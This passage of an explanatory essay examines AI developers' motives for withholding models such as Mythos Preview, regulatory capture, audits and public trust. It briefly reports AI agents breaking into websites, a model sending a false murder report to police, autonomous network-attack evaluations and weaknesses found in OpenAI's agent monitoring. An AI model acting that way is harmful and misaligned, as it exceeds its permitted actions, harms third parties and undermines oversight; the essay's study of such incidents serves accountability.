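The complaint about the 198 reviews was also fair in April, but Anthropic had largely answered it by late May. Anthropic reported on 22 May that reviewers, almost all from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 candidate flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical in severity. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4%, or 1,094, deserved the rating. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reported that nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the 23,019 candidate flaws of all severities.

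Better evidence comes from outside Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023 and could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models on the same tasks. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best.

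Those networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A month later, the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that this version completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

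The capability was therefore real, though another developer soon matched some of it. Anthropic had predicted in April that similar models would soon appear. By May, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also substantially exceeded the institute's forecast of how fast such skills would grow.

People can accept that the capability is real and still disagree about how dangerous it is. Hutchins thought that defenders had the advantage because they have far more money than criminals, and Flying Penguin argued that finding flaws faster would mean repairing them faster. The early figures give some reason to doubt this. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had repaired 75 by 22 May. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Many of the reports were recent, so more repairs were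 probably on the way, but the model was finding flaws much faster than volunteers could fix them, which would have left many open to an attacker with the same model.

None of this depends on why Anthropic held the model back. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the institute's task was to test the model, not to judge the company's motives. The flaws in Firefox existed even if executives thought only of the share price, and Anthropic reports that Mozilla, which makes the browser, fixed 271 of them while testing the model.

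### The dispute over motive

The timing is the sceptics' strongest evidence. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had developed safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such models. It repeated the point in *Expanding Project Glasswing*. On 9 June, 18 days after the first statement and nine weeks after the original announcement, it released a model of the same class to everyone. Fortune (2026) noted that the release came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Either the safeguards improved quickly in those 18 days, or Anthropic exaggerated in May how far off they were.

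But Anthropic kept part of the restriction. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes two products. Fable 5, for the public, had safeguards to stop people using it for hacking or asking about sensitive biology. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went only to users who already had access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic still limits Mythos 5.2 to vetted security specialists and life scientists, months after the news value of withholding it wore off. A company that wanted only the publicity could have quietly merged the two products. But a restricted professional version is also a good product to sell, and keeping it may cost Anthropic very little.

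Anthropic's cautious release of Mythos may also have been a sales pitch to a government that had blacklisted the company. RTÉ's *Fail Safe* points out that the Pentagon was then treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and that keeping officials informed about Mythos showed them what they stood to miss. RTÉ also found plenty of substance behind the caution. Officials took the warning seriously enough to summon the heads of large banks.

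Fortune first reported the model's existence in March after a data leak, so the publicity did not begin as a planned campaign either. Anthropic could still have decided to take advantage of the attention, and the evidence is consistent with the company both believing its warning and profiting from it.

### Calls for regulation as capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture. In October 2025 he claimed that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who called the attack "perplexing" and said that the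 company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Amodei also rejected the charge and that Hoffman, a prominent technology investor, took Anthropic's side.

The mechanism Sacks had in mind is plausible. Many costs of complying with a rule do not depend on a company's size. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million a year, a developer with revenue of $10 billion loses 0.05% of it, and a startup with revenue of $10 million loses half. The large developer can benefit overall because it loses a competitor. Open-weight developers face a further difficulty, because once people have downloaded a model, its maker cannot monitor how they use it or withdraw it. A rule that required either would effectively ban open-weight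 releases.

How a rule affects startups depends on how legislators write it. They could spare most startups by exempting companies below a certain revenue or by applying the rule only to the most expensive models. A large developer that supported such a rule would be asking for a burden that fell mainly on itself and its closest rivals. Sacks's charge is much stronger against a developer that opposes such exemptions.

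In July 2026 the argument moved to open models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined dozens of others in signing a letter in the dispute, but Anthropic did not. Amodei insisted that Anthropic had never called for a ban. He described less capable open models as "a public good", but wanted tighter controls on what could make powerful models dangerous, including the supply of advanced chips to authoritarian governments.

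Someone who feared powerful open models would hold that position, but it would also suit a company that sells closed ones, since the less capable models Amodei praised are the least likely to take its customers. But Amodei also said that banning American companies from using Chinese open models would do little to stop hostile governments or criminals. Such a ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competition, so a company seeking regulatory capture would have had good reason to support it or at least keep quiet.

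Critics also use the word "capture" for things that are not regulation. Flying Penguin called Project Glasswing regulatory capture disguised as restraint, although the project made no rules for anyone outside it. The charge has some basis, because Anthropic invited other AI companies to help it set industry standards, and voluntary standards can later become law. But Anthropic also suggested in the same announcement that an independent body might take over the work.

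### Voluntary steps that forestall law

Economists studying industry in general have most carefully developed the charge that firms restrain themselves to forestall regulation. Egorov and Harstad (2015), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, model a firm whose conduct a regulator wants to change. At any moment the firm can permanently restrain itself, or the regulator can impose rules. Both prefer self-restraint to public rules, because rules mean paperwork for the firm and enforcement costs for the regulator. But the firm would most like to carry on as before, the outcome the regulator likes least.

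In equilibrium, the firm and the regulator each act at random times, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between acting and waiting. If the regulator were certain that the firm would restrain itself soon, it would wait and save the cost of enforcement, but if the firm were certain that the regulator would wait, it would do nothing.

Let c be the yearly cost of restraint to the firm and k the extra yearly cost if the restraint comes through public rules. Let s be the yearly benefit of restraint to the regulator, q its yearly cost of enforcing rules, and r the rate at which both discount the future. Then

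rate of self-restraint = r(s − q)/q

rate of public regulation = rc/k

With invented values of c = 4, k = 1, s = 10, q = 2 and r = 5% a year, both rates come to 0.2 a year. One side or the other therefore acts after two and a half years on average, with an even chance that it is the regulator. If the regulator acts now, it gets 10 − 2 = 8 a year. If it waits for the firm, it may get the full 10, but later, which is also worth 8 after discounting for the delay. The firm restrains itself just often enough to keep the regulator waiting, because less frequent restraint would bring in the rules at once and more frequent restraint would concede more than necessary.

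Restraint in this model is all or nothing, so "just enough" refers to timing. Egorov and Harstad describe another model, by the economist David Baron, that deals with the amount of restraint. In that model, the firm satisfies the government's demands up to the point where any attempt at further regulation would end in gridlock.

The firm gains from this waiting game. If it could not credibly restrain itself, the regulator would impose rules immediately, which would cost the firm 5 a year. With the option of self-restraint, the firm's expected cost is equivalent to 4 a year. The regulator gets 8 either way. Activists and others who want the conduct to stop lose about 11% of the value of immediate regulation because of the delay.

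Expensive enforcement makes the delay longer. If q doubles to 4, the regulator is willing to wait even for a smaller chance of saving that money, so the firm can restrain itself less often. The average wait rises to 3.6 years. The chance that public rules end the wait also rises, from 50% to 73%, because the firm is slower to act.

Activists respond with boycotts, whose purpose depends on whether a regulator is active. Without an active regulator, they boycott to make the firm give in. Greenpeace did this in 1995 when Shell planned to sink an old oil storage platform, and sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by as much as 40% before the company dropped the plan. With an active regulator, a boycott in the model doesn't change the rate of self-restraint, but it coincides with faster public regulation. If activists lose a tenth as much from boycotting as they would gain from restraint,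 the rate of public regulation in the example is 0.245 a year during a boycott, compared with 0.2 after one. Years of boycotts failed to make Nestlé change how it marketed infant formula, but governments eventually intervened.

By this logic, people who boycott an AI developer under an active regulator should hope for a law more than for voluntary change by the company. Activists would not keep up an expensive boycott unless it made regulation more likely, so in equilibrium a continuing boycott does make regulation more likely. Egorov and Harstad do not assume that the regulator cares about the boycott. In *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries* (2018), on the LSE USAPP blog, they add that boycotts should work best where customers can easily switch to a similar product.

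The model fits AI imperfectly, mainly because it assumes that self-restraint is permanent. A developer can rewrite its safety framework or later release a system it withheld. A regulator who understood this would have much less reason to wait. If governments delay regulation because of promises that companies can withdraw, they are making a mistake that the model's rational regulator would avoid, and the public loses more than the model suggests. The model also leaves out voters, so it can't account for the possibility, which experiments have tested, that voluntary steps weaken public support for legislation.

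In the model, even a firm with purely strategic motives does something useful when it restrains itself, because the regulator prefers that outcome to public rules. The harm comes from the delay beforehand. Someone who suspects a developer of forestalling can therefore accept its safety measures and still reject the suggestion that they are a reason to postpone legislation.

### Telling strategy from sincerity

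A developer's motives become visible when caution and self-interest recommend different things. Each charge predicts different conduct at such moments.

| Charge | What a strategic developer would do | What a sincere developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Publicise dangers that imply power, and drop restrictions once the product is ready to sell | Also disclose embarrassing faults, and keep restrictions that have become costly and dull |
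| Regulatory capture | Support rules that weigh most on small or open-weight rivals | Support exemptions for low-risk rivals, and accept rules that weigh most on itself |
| Forestalling | Take voluntary steps when a law looks likely, and relax them when the threat passes | Respond to evidence of danger whatever legislators are doing, and support turning its own promises into law |

The forestalling test follows from Egorov and Harstad's formulas, in which the firm's rate of self-restraint depends on the regulator's costs and benefits, not on how much activists suffer. A developer that restrains itself to forestall regulation would become more careful if enforcement became cheaper, but would not react to a new danger that left the regulator's costs and benefits unchanged.

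For Mythos Preview, two sets of internal records would help most. The first would show whether Anthropic had enough computing capacity in April to serve the model to the public. If it did not, Anthropic gave up little by withholding the model, and the restriction was a weaker signal than it appeared. The second would show how the safeguards performed in tests between 22 May and 9 June. A large improvement would explain why Anthropic released a model of this class so soon after writing that nobody could yet do so safely. If the safeguards had hardly changed, the approaching share sale would be a more likely explanation.

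## The case for checking developers instead of trusting them

Anthropic's internal records could probably settle the argument about why it withheld Mythos Preview, but outsiders have no right to see them. Some people conclude that governance should not depend on judging a developer's intentions. If an independent inspector can establish whether a company's safeguards work, the public does not have to guess whether its chief executive is sincere. Verification here means that someone with access to the evidence checks a developer's claim without relying on the developer's word.

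### From principles to verifiable claims

Much of this thinking goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a paper that 59 people from AI companies, universities and policy institutes published in April 2020. Brundage, Avin and colleagues noted that many companies had adopted ethical principles, but that these were not binding and outsiders were badly placed to judge whether a company followed them. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, which they defined as falsifiable statements that people can use evidence and arguments to judge as more or less likely to be true. This standard is looser than mathematical proof, so an auditor might finish fairly confident that a claim is true without being certain.

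The paper compared AI with flying, where passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the laws, institutions, norms and technology that surround it, not because of its publicity about safety. It added that recent airline crashes had shown how much vigilance even this system needs.

Brundage and his co-authors proposed three kinds of tools. Institutional tools include outside audits, rewards for people who find faults, and shared reports of accidents. Software tools include audit trails, which are records that let an investigator reconstruct how an accident happened. Hardware tools include precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, which could help outsiders check what a company is doing with its machines. They thought the tools would also benefit careful developers, who could prove what they now only assert.

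Three years later, the AI Now Institute and two advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and EPIC, took a harder line in their joint framework, *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023). It starts from the position that, with the industry's leaders, "blind trust in their benevolence is not an option". The groups asked governments to enforce existing laws at once, write clear prohibitions that are easy to administer, and make companies prove at every stage that their systems are not harmful.

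The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. An uncertain case ends in release if a regulator has to prove harm, and in delay if the company has to prove safety. The AI Now Institute points to medicines, where a company must give regulators its trial results before it can sell a drug, and only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials is approved. The framework does not call for the same system for AI. A drug has an intended use and a dose, whereas people use a general AI model for thousands of purposes, and nobody could prove it harmless in all of them. Regulators would have to specify which harms a company must rule out and which tests count, so they would still need verifiable claims.

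AI Now supports audits that help to enforce the law but opposes audits that replace it. It rejects any system that relies mainly on audits that a company does itself (first-party) or hires a contractor to do (second-party). It thinks these audits strengthen the largest companies, overburden small ones and get in the way of regulators. But it also wants the law to require yearly assessments with independent third-party audits. The auditors would have full access to the system and its data, and the public would be able to read the assessments.

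### How to check a claim

A useful check has four steps. The developer makes a claim that could turn out to be false, an independent party gets access to the evidence, that party publishes what it finds, and the developer faces consequences based on the findings.

Consider the claim "we test our models rigorously". No auditor could mark it false, because almost any amount of testing is rigorous by somebody's standard. A company that wanted an auditor to check it could write this instead:

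> Between 1 January and 30 June 2027 we released no new model until we had run all 40 tests on the list we published on 1 December 2026. We ran them on the same version of the model that we released. Whenever a model exceeded a danger threshold on that list, our board received the result in writing at least seven days before the release.

The company and its list are invented, but an auditor could check such a claim by comparing the release dates with the test logs, confirming that the model in the logs was the one on sale, and reading the board's papers. The claim would be false if even one test were missing.

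The new version is also narrower, because it doesn't establish whether the 40 tests are any good, and a company could choose 40 that it expected to pass. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, notes that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability, so a developer can present a more capable model as a safer one. An auditor therefore needs permission to criticise the choice of tests as well as to confirm that the tests were run.

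How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim. Logs and board papers are enough to check the claim above. To check a claim that safeguards prevent misuse, the auditor has to try to get past them rather than rely only on the company's summary of its own results.

Publishing every audit report matters because a company that can withhold bad reports can keep commissioning audits until it gets a good one. Suppose a false claim has a 20% chance of passing an audit. A developer that privately commissions five independent audits has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass, which it can then publish. To judge that pass, the public would need to know about the other four audits.

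According to Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, OpenAI publicly committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its safety team, but later left the team with 1% to 2%. The promise was specific enough to check, but it gave outsiders no access to the company's records and set no penalty for falling short.

Checks can lead to rewards instead of penalties, and Arbel prefers rewards, such as a tax credit of perhaps 10% for customers who use certified systems, or priority in government contracts. Rewards are easier to get through an American government that dislikes regulation, because they don't require any company to stop what it is doing. He points to a US workplace safety programme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industry's average. The comparison probably overstates the programme's effect, because workplaces that were already safe had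 the most reason to join. Rewards need audits as much as penalties do, because a tax credit for safety gives careless companies a new reason to exaggerate their safety.

### When voluntary promises improve a race

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) used a mathematical model of a race between developers and found that promises make the race safer if someone punishes those who break them.

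In the model, two developers race to complete W steps of work. A developer that takes precautions pays a cost c at each step and moves at speed 1. One that skips them pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. The two share a small benefit b at each step in proportion to their speeds, and whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize, B, which they split if they tie. But a developer that skips precautions has a probability p of causing a disaster and losing everything it has gained.

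Two careless developers finish s times as fast as two careful ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. If the prize is large enough to swamp the other amounts, they do better than two careful ones when s(1 − p) is greater than 1. A careless developer that is equally likely to face a careful or a careless rival expects 3s(1 − p) times as much as a careful one, so carelessness can spread even when it leaves both developers worse off. Between these two thresholds the developers face a dilemma:

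1 − 1/s < p < 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the dilemma arises when the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers take precautions without any pressure, and below it, both gain from taking the risk.

The table gives each developer's average payoff per step at a 50% risk, using values from the study (b = 4, c = 1, W = 100 and B = 10,000).

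| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Developer takes precautions | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer skips them | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Each developer earns more by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does. They both end up with 38.5, although they could have had 51.

Han and his co-authors then let developers promise to take precautions before the race begins. The promise takes effect only if both make it. They compared five strategies:

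- promise, keep the promise, and punish a partner who breaks it
- promise and keep it, but leave the punishing to others
- promise and cheat
- refuse to promise, and skip precautions openly
- refuse to promise, but take precautions anyway

Punishment slows both the developer that cheats and the developer that punishes it. In a second version of the model, an outside institution punishes cheats instead. The researchers simulated 100 developers that tended to copy whichever strategies were earning more.

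At low risk, most developers openly skipped precautions. At intermediate risk, developers who promised to take precautions and punished broken promises came to dominate, and at high risk, most took precautions without needing a promise. The researchers compared this with a system that punishes all risk-taking, even by developers who had promised nothing. When that punishment was strong and easy to impose, it also suppressed risks that were worth taking. When it was less efficient, skipping precautions remained common over much of the dilemma range. Adding voluntary promises reduced both problems.

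Promises help partly by showing which developers refuse to make them. Developers that promise and punish take precautions only with partners that have also promised, so a developer that openly takes risks cannot exploit them. The drawback is that careful developers protect themselves by racing whenever a rival will not commit.

To eliminate cheats, punishment must hurt them considerably more than it hurts the punisher. Someone must also notice the cheating, which is assumed in the model. In practice, that would often require an audit, and if audits caught only one breach in four, the average penalty would fall to a quarter of its nominal size.

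The researchers favour voluntary promises over blanket rules because regulators rarely know in advance how risky a new technology is. But the payoffs in their model include only what developers win and lose. At a 20% risk of disaster, two careless developers earn about 123 per step between them, compared with 102 for two careful ones, so the risk is worth taking in the model. If a disaster also did more than about 106 in harm to the public on the same scale, precautions would be better. People who worry about catastrophes think the harm to the public would far exceed the developers' profits, so in their view the range in which freedom to refuse is harmless would be very small. In earlier work with more than two developers, the range in which they take precautions without pressure disappeared as the number of developers grew.

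### Two checks in late 2026

Companies have begun to let outsiders evaluate their AI systems. AI developers, independent experts and the Trump administration have all promoted this as a way to make AI safer without slowing it down. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards and that the findings had helped it strengthen those safeguards.

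METR and Redwood had unusually good access. Each sent a researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff during the three-week exercise. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to give the public only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they were not free to disclose what the company removed. They also had not verified OpenAI's repairs. Readers can be fairly confident that the weaknesses were real, because the reviewers and the company agree about them, but they have only OpenAI's word that the weaknesses are gone.

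Almost the reverse happened with a claim about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online communication private, because the public got an official verdict but no evidence. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, but withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

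A government agency had already confirmed that there was something to announce. Without that confirmation, a sceptic could have dismissed the announcement of a powerful but secret discovery as a company using danger as advertising. On 2 December the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say who had made the discovery. The link to Anthropic and OpenAI rests on the companies' own statements that the American warning referred to their findings.

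Secrecy is easier to defend here than in most audits, because publishing the evidence could help attackers, but it still limits what outsiders can conclude. They have good reason to believe that the weaknesses exist, and both companies are acting as if they do, having moved the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. But nobody without the discovery dates can check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". The two governments' statements are also less independent than they look, because the British agency had learned of the matter from its American partner through classified channels.

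### Making false claims expensive

Neither of these checks included a penalty for developers that misled the public, but US consumer-protection law can provide one. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, which may include selling a product with false claims about its safety. In 2023, AI Now urged the FTC to use this power and noted that the agency had already forced some companies to delete algorithms trained on improperly obtained data.

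Such a law can turn cheap talk into a costly signal. In the earlier example, a safety statement cost any developer 5 and brought a benefit of 100 if people believed it, so careful and careless developers both made one. If a false statement has a 20% chance of leading to a penalty of 500, the careless developer's expected cost rises to 105, and it does better to stay silent. The careful developer still pays 5, because its statement is true. If the chance of a penalty is only 10%, the careless developer's expected cost is 55, and it makes the statement again. Audits and fines therefore reinforce each other, since the same fine deters more when false statements are more likely to be caught.

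The FTC began testing this approach on AI developers in 2026. It disclosed an investigation on 30 September, after AI agents broke into websites and other systems in a series of incidents. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency confirmed it was looking for possible violations of consumer-protection law. It asked for marketing materials as well as records of incidents and safeguards, which would let it compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. Misleading claims about safety or capabilities are among the agency's concerns, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

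On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) first reported. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filing to sell shares, warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and design changes to its models. By 4 November the FTC had taken no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI, and an investigation is not an accusation. States can use similar laws. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general had just sued OpenAI for allegedly violating consumer-protection law.

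This kind of enforcement could lead companies to disclose less. American courts tend to treat vague boasts as harmless exaggeration, so "we take safety seriously" carries much less legal risk than the statement about 40 tests. A cautious legal department might delete every claim specific enough to be useful. Fear of investigation might also discourage admissions like the one Anthropic made in October, that one of its models had sent a false murder report to the Philadelphia police. A duty to disclose would reduce both problems, because silence would be a violation too. Some laws already require developers to publish safety frameworks, and a task force created by President Trump has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately.

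### Objections to relying on auditors

Auditors may go easy on companies that choose and pay them. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 developers are careful. Suppose all 100 claim to follow their safety rules, but only the careful ones do. If a strict auditor passes 95% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, a developer that passes has a 67% chance of being careful. An auditor who wants to be hired again might pass 70% of the false claims instead. That would lower the chance to 37%, about the same as for a developer that has only published a statement of principles.

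One remedy is for all developers to pay into a common fund from which a regulator appoints and pays the auditors. Brundage and his co-authors recognized the difficulty in 2020, and their first recommendation was a task force to study how to conduct and finance third-party audits. But auditors can also depend on developers for access. METR and Redwood are non-profits, yet they could enter OpenAI's offices only because OpenAI invited them, and an evaluator that hopes for another invitation has a reason to be tactful. This may be the best argument for making audits compulsory, unlike those in the September 2026 accord, since an auditor with a legal right of access would not depend on the developer's goodwill.

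Reuters has reported that companies worry about evaluators using audits to take proprietary information to rivals. OpenAI addressed this by accompanying the reviewers on site and having them use company devices that never left the premises. Precautions like these protect confidential information and leave the auditor free to publish its conclusion. When a company needs to remove something from a report, the auditor could at least disclose the removal and say whether the missing material would change the conclusion.

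A shortage of experts is harder to fix. Two researchers spent three weeks on the monitoring of one of the world's largest AI developers. The people who understand such systems have often worked for the companies that build them. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, was at OpenAI in 2020 and co-wrote the paper on verifiable claims, which recommended that governments pay for computing power so that academics could test companies' claims. That would increase the number of experts over time. Clear rules would also reduce the need for rare skills. For example, AI Now wants to ban AI systems that infer people's emotions, and it is much easier for an inspector to check whether a company sells such a system than whether its assessment of catastrophic risk is sound.

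Checking developers still requires somebody to trust the inspector, as Onora O'Neill points out. Someone who reads an audit moves their trust from the developer to the auditor, which is an improvement only if the auditor has less to gain from a favourable answer or if other people can check the auditor's work. The FTC's investigation is one such check, since it covers METR as well as the two developers, both of which had used METR to analyse safety incidents. But the FTC isn't an entirely neutral outsider, because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's AI task force. Using several checkers funded by different parties would help, since they are less likely to share the same reason to overlook problems.

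Brundage and his co-authors conceded that not every important claim can be verified, and promises about the future are the hardest to verify. An auditor who can confirm that a company ran its tests last year still cannot confirm that it will stop training a model next year when a rival is about to overtake it. Outsiders have to rely instead on the company's record and incentives, or on a law that takes the decision away from the company.

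## Whether signals of caution raise public trust

Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, even though the companies have warned about their own technology for years. People who defend such signals of caution expect the public to notice them and think better of the developer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 3% of adults had a lot of trust in these leaders, 21% had some, 29% had not so much, and 45% had none at all.

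Trust might have been even lower without the signals, so this low level does not prove that they failed. Changes in trust over time and differences between developers are more informative, though neither is easy to interpret.

### How much trust there is

Other surveys, worded differently, also found more doubt than trust. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* covers a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, in which 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. In that survey, 15% trusted AI companies with decisions about the development and use of AI, the lowest share for any institution, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. The result is unflattering to Anthropic,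 but it also supports the company's argument for outside testing.

British opinion looks similar. Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that 59% had an unfavourable view of AI companies, compared with 50% for large technology companies in general. People who use AI every day were the only group with a favourable view on balance.

In the United States, trust seems to have risen until 2025 and then fallen. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports answers to the question "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" (as worded by Bentley University, Gallup's partner in the survey). In 2026, 27% answered "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 but more than in 2023 or 2024. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. The question covers every business that uses AI, so it is only a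 rough guide to opinion of developers.

*The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) tracks net trust in individual AI brands, which is the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. The average across ten brands rose from about 6 points in January 2025 to 12 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Laughlin notes that the decline coincided with news of layoffs blamed on AI, chatbots that harmed people's mental health or privacy, and deepfakes. These are plausible causes, but the tracking does not test them.

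Laughlin found that in the year to April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT rose by 9.9 points in India and 8.2 in Brazil, but fell by 1.4 in the United States and 6.5 in Australia. OpenAI issues the same warnings worldwide, so the warnings alone cannot explain these differences. Local news, or how useful people find the product, must matter as well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes international Ipsos polling on whether people trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data. The share who did was 50% in 2023, 47% in 2024 and 48% in 2025, although the set of countries changed.

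### Why the figures differ so much

Trust varies partly because people are judging different things. Someone who uses a chatbot can tell whether its answer helped but cannot see what the company does with a model it has not released, so they can reasonably like the product and distrust its maker. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026 in which 50% thought AI was good for them personally, but 42% thought it was good for society. Trust in the technology also depends on the task. YouGov found in December 2025 that only 18% of British adults trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions.

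Answers to survey questions about AI leaders also reflect views on wealth, fame and party politics. In early October 2026, Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 36% of Americans had a favourable view of Elon Musk and 56% an unfavourable one, but among Republicans favourable views exceeded unfavourable ones by 31 points. This partisan difference is unlikely to reflect disagreement about the safety practices of Musk's AI company.

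The answer options matter at least as much. Nearly everyone in the Quinnipiac poll gave an opinion of AI leaders, and 74% expressed little or no trust. Laughlin instead asked 1,048 adults in May whether they agreed with various statements about AI companies. Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders were generally credible and trustworthy, but only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people ran the companies. A large group evidently agreed with neither statement. Those people probably have no firm view, and many would choose "not so much" or "none" if a pollster pressed them for an answer.

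Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names* reports that CNBC and Generation Lab surveyed 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 in the summer of 2026, and that about 76% distrusted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The question was "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?", according to Wilkins (2026) in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*. Respondents apparently couldn't answer that they didn't know, since trust and distrust add up to 100% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Navigator Research found that 83% of American adults were unfamiliar with Amodei, so much of the 76% may reflect distrust of technology executives in general, from people who had never heard of him.

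### Whether developers known for caution score higher

If caution raises trust, a developer known for it should score higher among people who know the company. Anthropic is the natural test, since it has made caution a larger part of its public identity than its rivals have. In Laughlin's tracking, respondents say whether they trust each brand to do the right thing, and they can answer "don't know". The figures below are for US adults in March and April 2026, and the last column excludes people without an opinion.

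| Brand | Trust a lot or some | Trust not much or not at all | No opinion | Trust, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | 70% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |

Anthropic scores better than OpenAI on this measure, but worse than Google's and Microsoft's products. That ranking matches familiarity with a company's other products more closely than it matches caution. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a survey of 1,566 registered voters in early May, found a similar pattern. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft had an average net favorability of +20 points, while Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had ratings between −20 and −42. When asked which of the eight companies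 they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% of voters chose none or were unsure. Google ranked first among the companies, with 10%.

Only about a quarter of adults have an opinion of Anthropic, and many of them probably follow technology closely or use AI at work. Laughlin found that people with high incomes and degrees trust AI brands in general more than other people do. Some of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI may therefore reflect who has heard of Anthropic.

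Anthropic's lead is much larger in reputation rankings. It came 15th in the 2026 Axios Harris ranking of 100 highly visible brands, while OpenAI came 68th (Axios, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with Veleonis, where voters viewed Anthropic negatively by at least 20 points. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of people, and regular AI users tend to think better of AI companies. In Veleonis's sample, 60% used AI tools rarely or never, whereas 56% of respondents to Navigator Research's October survey used AI every week.

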